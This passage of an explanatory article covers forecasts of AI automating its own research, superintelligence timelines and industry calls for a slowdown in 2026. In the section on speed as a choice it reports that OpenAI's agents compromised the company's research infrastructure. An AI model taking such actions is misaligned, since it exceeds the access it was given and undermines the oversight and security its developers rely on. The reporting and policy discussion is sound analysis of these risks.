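But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably helped more than earlier ones. In the October polls, for example, the figure doubled from six times to twelve. If the newer internal model scores ten points more than Mythos 5, that is 7% per point, but if it scores only five points more, it is 15%, right at the threshold. Neither the polls nor the 15% threshold is reliable enough to decide between these cases. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

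They also mention a test of research judgement in which Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These results may be compatible with the poor judgement of the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, because an agent can choose well at a single point and still not notice, over six days, that its whole approach has failed.

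Better data would help more than further modelling. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could publish all of this without revealing their methods.

### How long from automated research to superintelligence?

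Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report would put full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation is weak because METR found a change of pace over one year, not a long-term trend in the pace. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind several times about possible obstacles.

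Past forecasts of acceleration seem to have been too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a pilot study by METR in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR's result for Anthropic does not meet that condition, but it makes the 8% estimate look low.

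The time from automated research to superintelligence is a separate question. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives about nine months later. Zvi thinks the current speed-up is several months ahead of that scenario. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used an economic model to estimate how much progress would speed up once AI had fully automated AI research. They thought there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

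Such forecasts depend on two unknowns: how far superintelligence is from an automated researcher, and how much faster progress would be once that researcher exists. If the distance is ten years at the old pace, a constant twofold speed-up would cover it in five years and a tenfold speed-up in one. METR's report is about the period before full automation, so it is better evidence about when AI might take over the research than about what would happen next.

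The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, which the company considers unlikely. AI might keep making research more efficient while people choose its direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might take over its own improvement completely. Anthropic thinks it is currently on the second path, where progress would be very fast even if research were never fully automated.

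### Speed as a choice

All these estimates assume companies will go as fast as they can, but in 2026 some deliberately slowed down. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it tightened the security of its research environments.

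Pausing work on one model can delay that model without slowing a company's research much. In August, OpenAI further restricted work on Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total dropped by only about 2%. Rules meant to slow research itself would also have to cover how the freed chips are used.

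*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules just as the company published its figures on how AI is speeding up its research. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, while METR was still examining his company's data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump opposed the idea. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already argued for an international way to slow or pause AI development that each side could verify. A developer that slows down alone risks losing its lead, so the pace may depend more on whether competitors would slow down too than on what any one company wants.
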